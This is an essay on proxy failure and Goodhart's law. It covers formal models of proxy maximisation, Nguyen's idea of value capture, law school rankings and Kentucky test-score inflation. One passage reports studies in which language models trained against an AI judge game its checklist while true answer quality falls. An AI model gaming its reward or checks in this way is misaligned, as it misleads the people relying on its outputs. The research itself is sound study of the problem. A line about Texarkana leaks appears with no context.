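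The two Balance conditions assume less about value than Compactness does. Compactness requires utility to be measured on a numerical scale, although the choice of zero and unit doesn't matter. Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states. So someone who doubts that good research comes in units can still accept Neth's argument. But the argument assumes that the ordering exists independently of the proxy and stays the same while people maximise the proxy. A philosopher who thinks that our ways of judging research determine what counts as good research would dispute this.

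Adding the missing features to the proxy does not always solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studied proxies that increase with every feature people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. If the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to even the worst of the states in which nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. In the paper's example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

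Their result shows that such proxies exist, not that people are likely to choose one. In the happiness and beauty example, maximising a proxy that includes beauty leads to the same corner as maximising one that omits it only if the proxy gives happiness at least 19 times the weight of beauty. Giving happiness three times the weight leads to a utility of about 6.23, which is above the starting value of 6 and not far below the maximum, so in this example even a rough allowance for beauty prevents most of the harm.

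### What a proxy costs

Neth defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible utility minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy, so it is negative if people end up better off than they began. The figures for the happiness and beauty example are below, with losses calculated before rounding.

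| Starting state | Utility at the start | Utility after maximising happiness | Highest feasible utility | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

Ideal proxy loss is the most utility it would be worth giving up to maximise true utility instead of the proxy. If finding out about beauty and taking it into account used up the equivalent of 1 unit of utility, people would end up with 5.64 instead of 4.25. That would be worthwhile for those who started at (2, 2), but those who started at (3, 3) already had 6 and would do better to keep what they had. These comparisons require utilities whose differences are meaningful, so they assume more than the Balance conditions.

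### The dilemma

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, advises people to maximise a utility function, and Neth asks which one they should use. A function that captured everything they care about would be too complicated to write down, so any function they can write down leaves things out, and maximising it will eventually be bad by the standard of what they care about. Neth thinks this is a problem for cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) in so far as they try to maximise a fixed metric.

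Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to estimate how complicated an adequate function would have to be. In their model, a designer describes what is valuable to an extremely capable agent that cares only about outcomes. The designer has in effect to supply a long list of acceptable outcomes, because any single one may turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that each outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which is far from how people judge new cases. They extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the list might still have to be just as long.

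The other side of the dilemma is less serious than it looks, because the bad result comes from maximising a proxy to the limit. A planner who uses cost-benefit analysis to choose among three routes for a road is not doing that, and a department head who looks at the publication count to see who might need help is not maximising anything. Neth accepts that proxies may be harmless when people don't optimise them too hard, and that they can make things better in the short run.

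Training an AI is closer to maximisation in the model's sense, and researchers have recorded similar curves there. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a language model when a weaker AI judge found that its medical answers met a checklist of criteria. A stronger judge, whose marks were not used in training, also scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.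 Rewarding the same checklist criteria in groups that had to be met together, instead of adding up the points, recovered a third of the loss, so missing criteria were only part of the problem. In creative and other writing, by contrast, AI judges preferred the trained model. Both experiments used a second measure in place of true utility, so strictly they show a proxy diverging from what is probably a better proxy.

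### Ways out

One reply to the dilemma is that nobody has to write down a utility function. Decision theory asks only that people's preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers a to b and b to c to prefer a to c. Theorems show that people who obey the axioms choose as if they were maximising some utility function. Neth answers that this gives very little guidance. A head who always prefers the longer list of publications, whatever is on it, has transitive preferences. Neth's answer is convincing where one person sets targets for others, who need to know what to aim for, but less convincing for people making their own choices, who can often tell which of two options is better without a formula.

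Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested two other remedies. The first is to hold every omitted feature fixed. If people could do this, any gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in true utility. In the happiness and beauty example, maximising happiness with beauty held fixed would raise utility from 6 to 6.58, or from 4 to 6. The second is to keep changing the proxy. They define a feature's sensitivity as, roughly, how much utility changes for each unit of resources spent on it. At (4, 2), beauty's sensitivity is four times that of happiness. Someone who switched to maximising beauty at that point would raise utility until the two features were equal, and should then stop.

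Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that combining the remedies leads to the best state if the proxy always covers the most and least sensitive features and the features it omits stay constant. If the omitted features can change, people can still guarantee some improvement by updating the proxy, but only if the process wastes no resources and does not change the world faster than they can respond. If a process would destroy any amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, the safest policy is never to start it.

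Neth objects that people who could do all this would not need a proxy. They would have to know how every feature affects true utility in every state they reach, and hold constant things they may be unable to measure. The convergence proof also relies on Compactness. Using several proxies is more practical, but the proxies may all omit the same thing. For example, a department that tracks publications, citations and grants does not record whether anyone reads a colleague's drafts.

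Neth suggests maximising the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This is a form of controlled use: using a proxy while regularly checking it against the fuller value, and dropping it when it fails. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not how high it is. On the route above, those who started at (2, 2) would stop at a utility of 6 instead of ending at 4.25. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because utility may fall from the first step, and the method may never reach the best state.

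Some theoretical results support stopping early. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a fairly mild condition, even very little information about what is valuable is enough to build a proxy that improves on the starting point, provided that the agent pursues it weakly enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true goal as directions, and gives a stopping rule for someone who knows only the largest possible angle between them. The rule is to stop as soon as going further might make things worse for some goal within that angle of the proxy. Following it means giving up further improvement on most of the other goals within the angle.

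In practice, it is hard to notice that things are getting worse. A department may take ten years to discover that its papers have stopped mattering. Research might also decline because of a funding cut while the target was doing some good, or hold up because of a few excellent appointments while the target was doing harm. Those in charge of a target may prefer not to look, as Goodhart observed, though Neth leaves such institutional obstacles aside. Nobody can tell from the publication count that it has become misleading, so stopping in time requires people who can still recognise good research without the count and who care when they see less of it.

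## When a measure takes over what people care about

People who live with a measure for long enough may stop noticing or minding what it leaves out. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a relative's European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their goal for the day. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything it competed with.

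Nguyen calls it value capture when a measure takes over what people care about. The mathematical models of proxy failure leave out this change in people's concern for a value. People may even get more of the good for a while, since step counters do seem to make their owners walk more.

### Capture, incentives and controlled use

Nguyen's definition has three parts. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit version of one of those values, usually simplified, standardised or numerical. That version, unaltered, then comes to dominate the agent's reasoning about that part of life. The agent may have chosen this freely, and may have had no worked-out value beforehand. The agent can also be a group. Governments, for example, became intensely concerned with their place in the Human Development Index, a United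 Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, although no reward depended on it.

*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White 2024) sets out an earlier version of the definition, which included a further step in which our lives get worse. The 2024 definition drops this step, so capture is no longer harmful by definition and Nguyen has to argue that it does harm.

Suppose an office worker buys a step counter because she wants to be healthier. Like Nguyen, she takes health to mean something like feeling good in her body, moving easily, and losing the clumsy, broken feeling that comes from too many hours at a laptop. If her employer pays a bonus for 10,000 steps a day, she may pace the corridor every evening even though she thinks the scheme is absurd. This perverse incentive changes what she does but not what she values, so she stops pacing when the bonus ends. Nguyen makes the same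 distinction about American law school rankings. Administrators had to pursue rank whatever they valued, while most prospective students seem to have come to care about rank itself. While the bonus lasts, though, nobody can tell from the step count alone whether the worker wants the money or the steps.

She might instead aim at the step count for a few months, because "feeling good in my body" is hard to act on in a busy week. Then she asks whether she is happier and whether her body is working better. If not, she tries something else or adds other goals to the steps. She avoids capture because she still judges the counter by her fuller idea of health. But this kind of use can turn into capture. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

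### Keeping the word and losing the value

In wholesale capture, people come to describe their own values differently. Someone who entered a career for joy now says the point is money. The office worker, asked what she wants from exercise, answers "ten thousand steps".

Nguyen suspects that another form, application capture, is just as common. Here the worker still says that she cares about health, and means it, but she judges whether she has had a healthy week by the count. Neither a sore knee nor an afternoon in a canoe changes her assessment. In Nguyen's academic example, a scholar comes to judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal, and then writes more articles like the ones that did well. A survey of academics' values wouldn't detect this change, because the scholar would name truth and understanding as core values at any point in their career.

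Application capture can look exactly like controlled use from day to day, since in both cases someone professes a rich value and pursues a simple number. They differ in whether anything other than the number could persuade the person that the number is misleading. Application capture may also look like a false belief about how much steps contribute to health. But a worker who is only mistaken will change course when a doctor explains that the walking is ruining her knees. Under application capture, she may agree with the doctor and still feel that the day has been a failure because it is eleven at night and she has only 9,400 steps.

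Nguyen gives several reasons why people let this happen. One is that we tend to trust what is easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people more readily accept a claim when it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, and numbers are very familiar. The experiments tested belief in claims, and Nguyen suggests that the same habit also leads people to adopt values. Another reason is that clarity is pleasant. In most of life we are unsure what we should be doing and how well we have done it, and a score settles both. Scores are also easy to explain to others. Everyone understands 12,000 steps, but it can be hard to explain why running never suited you and climbing makes you feel marvellous.

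### The tailoring argument

Many people find cases like John and Shelley's disturbing, but Nguyen thinks it surprisingly hard to say why. His main answer is that our values should fit us. It can be set out in five premises:

1. The specific values people live by, such as a step goal or a taste for graceful climbs, suit some people and circumstances better than others.
2. People learn which values suit them by living under those values and attending to how it goes.
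3. People who adjust their values in response tend to live better than people who do not.
4. In value capture, people take a value as they find it and do not adjust it.
5. Institutions shape their metrics to meet their own needs, so an institutional metric is unlikely to suit a particular person by luck.

Value capture therefore tends to leave people with values that fit them badly, and their lives go less well as a result.

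The idea that we learn what to value from experience comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who calls it practical induction. Just as we use ordinary induction to form general beliefs from observed cases, we use practical induction to judge whether a goal is worth having from our experience of living with it. Interest and enjoyment count in the goal's favour, and boredom and listlessness count against it. In one of Millgram's examples, a woman called Michelle brings a tree back to life and learns that doing so is a pleasure. She also learns that it is a pleasure because it is a challenge, so she knows what else to try.

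Nguyen gives the example of his own rock climbing. New climbers usually try to work their way up a scale of difficulty, and some thrive on it, but Nguyen was miserable and came to dread his climbing days. He began to look for elegant climbs instead and to do them with as much delicacy and control as he could, and he came home restored. Groups can also learn what works for them by trial and error. Improvising comedians have found that it works to accept every suggestion and build on it, a rule that would fail in a philosophy seminar.

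The office worker might discover that she loves hills and hates pavements, or that she would rather swim. But she has little reason to find out while the step count is her goal. If the evening walk bores her, she treats the boredom as an obstacle to that goal, when it could be evidence that she has the wrong one.

Such feelings can mislead her. Learning an instrument is often dull at first, and someone who gave up every pursuit after the first tedious week would never get far enough to judge any of them. A more serious problem is that value capture may change the feelings themselves. Nguyen observes that people whose values have been captured can be wholehearted, energetic and entirely at one with their work. If a high step count now makes the worker happy, her happiness will seem to confirm that steps are worth pursuing. Nguyen would then have to say that she would have been better off with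 some other value that she never tried, which may be true but is hard to establish.

The argument also doesn't cover part of what is wrong in the holiday story. It is about how well a value fits the life of the person who holds it, but John and Shelley may have had a splendid time, and it was Nguyen's relative who missed the opera.

### Is it only the results that matter?

According to the tailoring argument, people who work out their own values end up with ones that fit them better, because they know more about their own temperament and circumstances than any distant institution can. The argument is instrumental and doesn't depend on working out one's own values being good in itself. Nguyen compares it with Hélène Landemore's defence of democracy, that citizens should deliberate because their combined knowledge produces better laws.

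If that is the whole argument, the way people settle their values deserves protection only for its results. A metric that happened to fit someone perfectly would do them no harm, even if they adopted it without thinking. If a perceptive friend chose all their values for them, and chose well, that would be as good as reflecting for themselves. Readers who find this unsettling probably believe that controlling one's own values matters for its own sake. Nguyen leans toward that view in his abstract, where he describes capture as outsourcing a core process of our autonomy. But he writes in a note that the autonomy argument is the one he is most undecided about. He relied on it in an earlier draft, then found that it did not hold up against the literature on relational autonomy, which stresses how much even the most autonomous people owe their values to others. He leaves open whether a more refined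 version could work.

Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in these cases but finds it unclear what, since a proxy that distorts our values may still be our only basis for a decision. Neth answers that maximising a proxy uses up whatever the proxy omits, which can happen without anyone's values changing. Both the worker who paces the corridor for a bonus and the one who has come to care about the number itself may lose their evenings with friends, but the first knows what she is missing and would like it back.

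### Consent and second thoughts

People often buy a step counter because they want to start caring about their step count. They have tried and failed to exercise for the sake of their health in general, and they hope that having a number to aim for will motivate them more. It seems odd to call this a loss of control.

Nguyen replies that agreeing to a value does not make it suit the person who agrees. He compares such a value to the licence agreement on a new phone, which the buyer can accept or refuse but cannot edit. The owner of a Fitbit likewise has no say in what counts as a step. An unsigned essay, *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, answers that the owner reflected earlier, when deciding to buy the device. Similarly, someone who resolves to eat the same breakfast every day has chosen to think about breakfast once instead of every morning. According to the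 essay, relying on a metric in this way is harmless as long as people adopt it willingly and occasionally check that their reasons still hold.

Anyone who makes those checks in earnest is engaged in controlled use, so Nguyen could accept all of this. The remaining dispute is over how many people do check. Nguyen suspects that a captured person becomes less likely to check, and calls this process value collapse. Values direct attention, and a very explicit value keeps it within sharp limits. Most experiences that could show someone what the value leaves out fall outside those limits, so the person has little reason to reconsider it.

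White, who applies the idea to online advertising and recommendation, says it needs evidence and offers some. In a 2011 experiment, participants learned to associate a colour with winning money. When they later had to search for something else, seeing that colour slowed them down, even though it no longer signalled a reward. White grants that a reward is not quite the same as a value and that a laboratory is not much like life online. The experiment shows that a colour once linked to a reward can briefly distract people, but not that a step goal can keep someone from noticing for years that she is bored.

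Nguyen's own history suggests that people do notice. In an interview in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he recalls entering philosophy because he loved large, strange questions, then becoming obsessed with the rankings of journals and departments. He wrote technical papers that bored him because the best-ranked journals accepted that kind of work. His boredom eventually made him notice, as dread had when he was climbing, and he asked himself why he had given up any chance of a lucrative career to write philosophy he hated, when only love of the subject could justify that choice. Value collapse may therefore be slow or partial in many cases, though people who never notice it would not write accounts like his.

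### When a cruder value is better

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, defends value capture, at least for some people. The values it leaves someone with may be wrong because they are false, or because holding them makes the person's life go worse. Usually values that are wrong in one way are also wrong in the other, but Ridge describes a case where they are wrong in only one. A woman would ideally drink in moderation. She enjoys wine with dinner, but she has a history of binges and an unusually high risk of alcoholism, which would destroy her career and her family. Any single glass is very unlikely to lead to that, so the pleasure seems worth the risk each time. If she decides glass by glass, she may end up running a risk that no amount of wine could justify.

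Believing that a drink is never worth it might help a woman who is trying to stay sober. Ridge thinks an app could instil that belief, and describes one that counts sober time to the minute and awards a chip at each milestone. The belief is false, since an occasional drink would be fine, but the app makes her better off by replacing a subtle and accurate value with a crude and inaccurate one.

The case needs an extra assumption, because if every glass carried the same small risk and was truly worth it, a thousand glasses would be worth it too. Deciding one glass at a time goes wrong only if each drink makes the next harder to refuse, or if she gives too little weight to the years ahead when she decides. Both are plausible given her history. Ridge partly has the second in mind when he compares her on different evenings to different players in a game where each does best by drinking, but all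 lose if everyone drinks.

Nguyen can allow the exception, since he describes capture as a trade-off rather than something always to avoid. But the woman probably does not need to be captured. She could adopt the rule because of everything else she cares about, refuse to reopen the question at dinner, and review it once a year when she is not tempted. Similarly, the office worker may need a rule that she does not renegotiate every rainy evening, but she can still ask every few months whether it is doing her any good. Ridge might answer that a rule she knows is too strict will not hold at the moment of temptation. However, he also reports evidence that people who believe they are one drink away from ruin may, after a single lapse, assume that all is lost and start to binge. So someone still needs to check how well a useful fiction is working.

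### Better numbers and borrowed values

Step counts leave out a lot, but Nguyen doubts that adding sleep, heart rate and mood would solve the problem, because the richer index would still be the same for everyone. A large institution needs a number that different people will apply in the same way in different places, and it can't have one if everyone may reinterpret it.

This objection applies only to standardised measures. One of Nguyen's own policies is to exercise every day until he gets a "pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling". This is a kind of test, and it works for him because he can recognise the feeling, but an insurance company couldn't administer it. The office worker could devise something similar, but she could no longer compare herself with her friends, which may have been much of the appeal.

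A metric can be harmful even when the goal is simple. Ridge quotes a passage from Nguyen's 2020 book that treats the language app Duolingo as an exception, because learning a language is a clear goal that loses little when turned into points. The games journalist W. Eric Martin describes a different experience in *Book Review* (Martin, 2026), his review of Nguyen's latest book. For a time he raced through the app's easiest lessons just before midnight to extend his run of consecutive days, and he learned next to nothing.

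Another objection is that all our values come from outside. We get them from parents, teachers, friends and religions, and nobody thinks a love of music is fake because a friend passed it on. Nguyen agrees, but he thinks the important question is whether people go on to adapt the values they receive. A friend once taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and he thinks she would have been disappointed if he still loved it in exactly her way ten years later.

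The tailoring argument seems right for jazz and exercise, but less obviously right for duties to other people. Someone who adopts a parent's rule against lying and never changes it has not clearly lost anything, and tailoring the rule to their own temperament may just be a way of making excuses. The argument is strongest for values whose main purpose is to make the holder's own life go well.

### Targets that people set together

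Some goods can be achieved only if many people pursue the same explicit goal. Nguyen mentions cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where a precise common target may be well worth what it leaves out. He distinguishes value capture from value swamping, which has the same structure except that the agent helps to draw up the simplified value. Nobody imposes this value, and it is simplified because so many people have to agree on it.

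Nguyen's example, slightly fictionalised, is a campaign to defend the humanities departments at his university against cuts. The members needed a few demands to put to the administration, which successive representatives could track for years. They chose a 5 per cent increase in posts soon and, over a longer period, a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour on the staff. Nguyen also wanted to press for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but nobody could think of a way to track those. Although everyone had a say, the goals captured only part of what the members cared about.

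The example is not quite a case of swamping, since nothing in it suggests that the members stopped caring about creativity. It would become one if, ten years on, they judged every appointment by whether it helped to meet the two targets. The example does show that a target can suit people badly even when they helped to set it. An institution's metric can suit people badly both because outsiders devised it and because it has to work for so many people, and consultation addresses only the first problem.

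Nguyen proposes value federalism, in which people could pursue some values on a very large scale, some in small communities and some alone, and keep each at its own scale. Countries similarly set some laws nationally and leave others to states or towns, because uniformity matters more for some laws than for others. A city might sensibly run a campaign to raise its residents' average step count without any resident having to define health by that count. Nguyen thinks the trouble starts when people habitually prefer the largest-scale version of a value and let it spread into fitness, music or family life.

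The unsigned essay objects that Nguyen has shown at most a loose connection between the scale of a goal and the benefit of simplifying it. Federalism also leaves the hardest cases unresolved. Education, for example, is both a private matter of what a particular child finds absorbing and a public matter of whether every child can read, and the proposal doesn't specify how to separate the two. But it is better than rejecting shared targets altogether, because people could keep a target and use it only for the work that needs it.

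### Why scores free us in games

Games are a puzzle here because a chess player accepts a simple, rigid goal that somebody else devised, cares about it intensely and doesn't tailor it at all, yet most players find this liberating. Nguyen takes up the puzzle in *The Score*, a book for general readers published in January 2026. Rothfeld reviewed it for the Washington Post in *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score*. She called the book profound and rigorous, and singled out its comparison between games and institutions.

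Part of Nguyen's explanation is that game designers choose a scoring system for the activity it will produce. Soccer's ban on using hands, for example, leads players to develop a skill with their feet that they would otherwise have no reason to learn. Institutions choose scores that will mean the same thing in different places, without concern for whether the resulting activity is worth doing. Players also tend to take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Party guests try hard at charades, but few of them mind afterwards who won. Games also end. In *Episode 634* of the podcast unSILOed, Nguyen uses the historian Johan Huizinga's idea of a "magic circle", a temporary space in which actions have a different meaning and little depends on the result. Institutional metrics have no such boundary, and in the book he calls them "an unbounded scoring system".

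By these standards, a step counter makes a poor game. Its makers count steps because steps are easy to count, and the goal resets every morning. If the office worker and her friends competed for one week and then put the step counters away, they would be much closer to playing a game.

*The Score* also covers more than gamification, the addition of points and rankings to ordinary activities. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), Nguyen says he set out to explain the past twenty years of algorithms and gamification, but came to see them as the latest stage of a 400-year movement to turn human life into data. He now prefers to speak of bureaucratisation. His climbing story supports the broader term, since nobody had added points to the rock and he had only taken a scale of difficulty too much to heart.

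The contrast between games and institutions is less sharp than the book suggests. Egerton (2025), in *The Gamification of Games and Inhibited Play*, argues that even games can be gamified. Since about 2005, the makers of most consoles have attached "achievements" or trophies to games, some for finishing a difficult level and others for arbitrary feats such as jumping rope 1,000 times. Players had long invented their own challenges, such as completing a game without one of its central tools. Egerton worries that when official achievements become the norm everywhere, they discourage players from deciding for themselves how to play. On this view, a score can confine players in games too, when they can no longer easily set it aside.

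Martin's review is harsher. He finds the book repetitive, and complains that after some 150 pages on the nature of metrics, Nguyen concludes that they share rather little with games, which made Martin wonder why he compared the two. His main objection is that Nguyen defines scoring systems too broadly. A list of countries by GDP is only a list until people treat it as a score, and once they see this they can often ignore it. Nguyen's 2024 paper partly allows for this, since it exempts people who use a metric merely as information. But besides displaying a count, a Fitbit sets a goal and shows the wearer whether she has met it.

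The two also disagree about BoardGameGeek, a website where users rate and review board games. Nguyen praises it as a hopeful case because he believes that its serious users pay little attention to the overall ranking. Martin, who has received many messages from those users, says that people care about the ranking a good deal and that publishers put it in their advertisements.

In his book's subtitle, Nguyen promises to explain how to stop playing somebody else's game, but he admits that he has no great answer. One of his students keeps a question on her phone, asking whether this is the game she really wants to be playing. That may be enough for someone with a step counter, who can take it off. Martin's son is in high school. He can decline to care about grades for their own sake, but he still has to get them because they will affect which colleges he can apply to.

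## How institutions change when a good is ranked or scored

Colleges will want to see Martin's son's grades because the people judging his application have never met him. His teachers could write a page on how he argues and what he finds hard, which might be a better guide to his education than any grade. Nguyen points out that teachers can also tailor written comments to the student, so a future nurse and a future journalist might get different advice on the same essay. But an admissions officer who can sort thousands of grade averages in a second can't put thousands of such comments in order. Nguyen cites a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who argue that standardised grades mainly served administrators and employers rather than teaching.

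### Why large institutions want numbers

In *Culture of Objectivity*, the historian Porter (1996) calls quantification "a technology of distance". He argues that private or tacit knowledge works best in close-knit groups, whose members share enough background to understand one another. Strangers need public and explicit rules. A number suits them because it means much the same to everyone who reads it, but only because somebody has already removed the context.

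Nguyen illustrates what is lost with two units of land. The hide, an old English unit, was the amount of land needed to support a household, whereas an acre is a fixed area. A king who gave each of his soldiers a hide would give them roughly equal livings, though a hide in a fertile valley would cover less ground than one on poor soil. If he gave them ten acres each, the plots would be equal in size, but some soldiers might go hungry. The hide is closer to what the soldiers care about, but only someone who knows the local soil and weather can tell how big one should be. Officials in a distant capital can administer acres without that knowledge.

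According to Wikipedia's *Hide (unit)*, the historical hide was in practice a unit of tax assessment that also determined how many men an estate owed the army, and estates with the same number of hides could differ greatly in size, even within one county. Landowners had good reason to want a low count, since it reduced what they owed, and the people with the local knowledge to assess an estate might well have been their neighbours.

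The political scientist James C. Scott describes the same shift from the state's side, as an effort to make society "legible" to officials. His example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) is a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so both use the name of the place it leads to. But several other towns nearby also have a Durham Road, so an injured driver who gave that name to an ambulance dispatcher might bleed to death. The state avoids this ambiguity by calling the road Route 77.

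Scott also argues that measuring things for official purposes can change them. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a proxy for size that an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but the people inside still lacked light and air. Scott writes that the harm to their health lasted more than a century.

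Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony went further and rebuilt the forests they were measuring. They first estimated how much timber the existing forests would yield, then replaced them with trees of one species and one age, planted in straight rows that were easy to count and cut. This worked well for nearly a century. Then yields fell, because the foresters had cleared away or driven out the undergrowth, insects and birds that maintained the soil. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the features that a proxy omits matter only for their own sake. In these forests, some of the omitted features also helped produce the timber, so ignoring them eventually reduced even the yield the foresters were trying to maximise.

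### Reactivity in law schools

Reactivity is the way people and institutions change because someone is measuring them. The sociologists Wendy Nelson Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Its ranking dominates the field and places every accredited school on a single scale, so a school can't easily point to another ranking in which it does better. For their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), they conducted more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. The AAUP review *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education* describes the resulting picture as fairly grim.

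One of the two mechanisms Espeland and Sauder identify is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief leads people to act in ways that make it true, as when a groundless rumour that a bank is failing causes a run that ruins it. Suppose that two law schools are equally good, but a quirk in one year's data puts one of them ten places lower. Some of the strongest applicants then choose the other school, and by the following year its students really are stronger. Part of the score also comes from academics and lawyers who rate the schools' reputations. Few of them know many of the schools well, so the previous year's rank may influence their ratings.

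This is almost the opposite of proxy failure. The ranking becomes more accurate over time because the schools come to resemble their positions in it, so rank does predict the quality of the students. If there is any harm, it is that one school gets the better students, and the money that follows them, by accident.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one quantity. One school might be good at training public defenders for its own city and another at placing graduates with large firms in New York. People can regard the schools as different without deciding which is better, but once a ranking puts the first 30 places below the second, the first school's dean has to explain why. Commensuration also exaggerates small differences, since schools with almost identical scores still receive different ranks.

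Espeland and Sauder found changes throughout the law schools. Admissions offices gave more weight to the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and moved scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some schools put weaker scorers into part-time programmes, which the ranking formula left out for years. Schools also sent brochures to the academics who filled in the reputation survey. Careers staff spent time tracking down graduates to record their jobs, which left less time to help students find jobs. Schools whose mission was to serve local or working-class students found that admitting these students could lower their rank, and some deans felt pressure to make their schools more like the others.

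These interviews are good evidence that the schools changed what they did, since the people describing the changes had often made them. They are weaker evidence about the quality of legal education. Nobody measured whether graduates became worse lawyers, and there was no group of unranked American law schools to compare with the ranked ones. In *Rating the Rankings* (2009), Espeland and Sauder say that most people view the consequences as harmful to education, which is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

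Some of the harm, however, arises because a school can rise in a ranking only if another falls. If every school spends an extra $100,000 on brochures, the ranks may not change, and every school has less to spend on teaching. The change in scholarships is harder to judge because that money still reached students, so whether the change was bad depends on what one thinks scholarships are for.

### Leaving the ranking

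In late 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop supplying data to *U.S. News*. It argued that the ranking formula undervalued public-interest careers, need-based aid and efforts to bring working-class people into the profession (Tipping the Scales, *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants' Choices, Study Finds*). Other schools followed, and by February 2023 TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* listed 42 schools.

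The magazine went on ranking them. It switched to figures that schools already had to give the American Bar Association, which accredits them, and changed the weights. The Harvard Crimson reports that the weight of LSAT scores fell from 11.25 to 5 per cent and that of undergraduate grades from 8.75 to 4 per cent. Their combined share fell from a fifth of the score to less than a tenth, so a school that admits a promising applicant with a poor test score should lose less rank. Two more law schools withdrew soon after the magazine announced the change, according to 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*.

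The boycott did little to change the order at the very top. A school that refuses to cooperate with a ranking still appears in it if the ranking relies on public data. *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (TaxProf Blog, 2025) shows Yale and Stanford tied for first in three successive editions. Over the same editions, Harvard moved from fifth to fourth to sixth, and New York University moved from fifth to ninth to eighth.

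It is less clear how much people still care about the rankings. Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip On Legal Academia's Soul* (2026) reports that in the latest survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan, 58 per cent of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige over the past couple of years. That was up from 51 per cent in 2023 but down from 62 per cent in the previous survey. An officer could believe this and still pursue a higher rank because the dean, the alumni and rival schools do.

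Applicants may care less about rankings than law schools assume. *The Decline & Fall of the US News Rankings*, a study quoted in Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024), suggested that schools might let the rankings influence their decisions less if prospective students were paying less attention to them. This fits poorly with Nguyen's picture of students who have come to value rank itself. Perhaps students have changed, or perhaps what they tell interviewers about rank does not reliably predict where they enrol. If the study is right, some schools have been distorting their admissions to please applicants who paid little attention to the rankings.

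### A second test in Kentucky

The law school research has no independent measure of legal education to compare with the ranking, but research on Kentucky's schools did have a second measure. In the early 1990s the state introduced a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and paid rewards to schools whose scores improved enough. Scores rose quickly. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the rise was real learning by comparing KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of similar skills that only a sample of pupils take and that brought Kentucky's schools no reward.

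Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on KIRIS rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but reading scores on NAEP did not rise. Math scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on KIRIS were roughly four times as large. Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college entrance test, were also flat through the 1990s, according to a Hoover Institution account of the reforms.

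The contractors in Texarkana had leaked the answers, but scores can inflate like this without a leak. Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that a test resembles an opinion poll, because it asks about a small sample of what pupils should know and uses the result to estimate how much of the rest they know. A poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election, but not if one party finds out who the 1,000 are and campaigns only to them. Teachers do something similar when they concentrate on the material that usually appears in the test. Even a test whose questions are all worthwhile can therefore give inflated results if teachers neglect other worthwhile material to prepare for it.

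The comparison shows that the KIRIS gains overstated what pupils had learned. It does not show that they learned less than before, since NAEP reading scores stayed flat and mathematics scores rose. Pupils may also have learned things that KIRIS tested and NAEP did not. But if the KIRIS reading gains had reflected a general improvement in reading, NAEP reading scores should have risen somewhat too.

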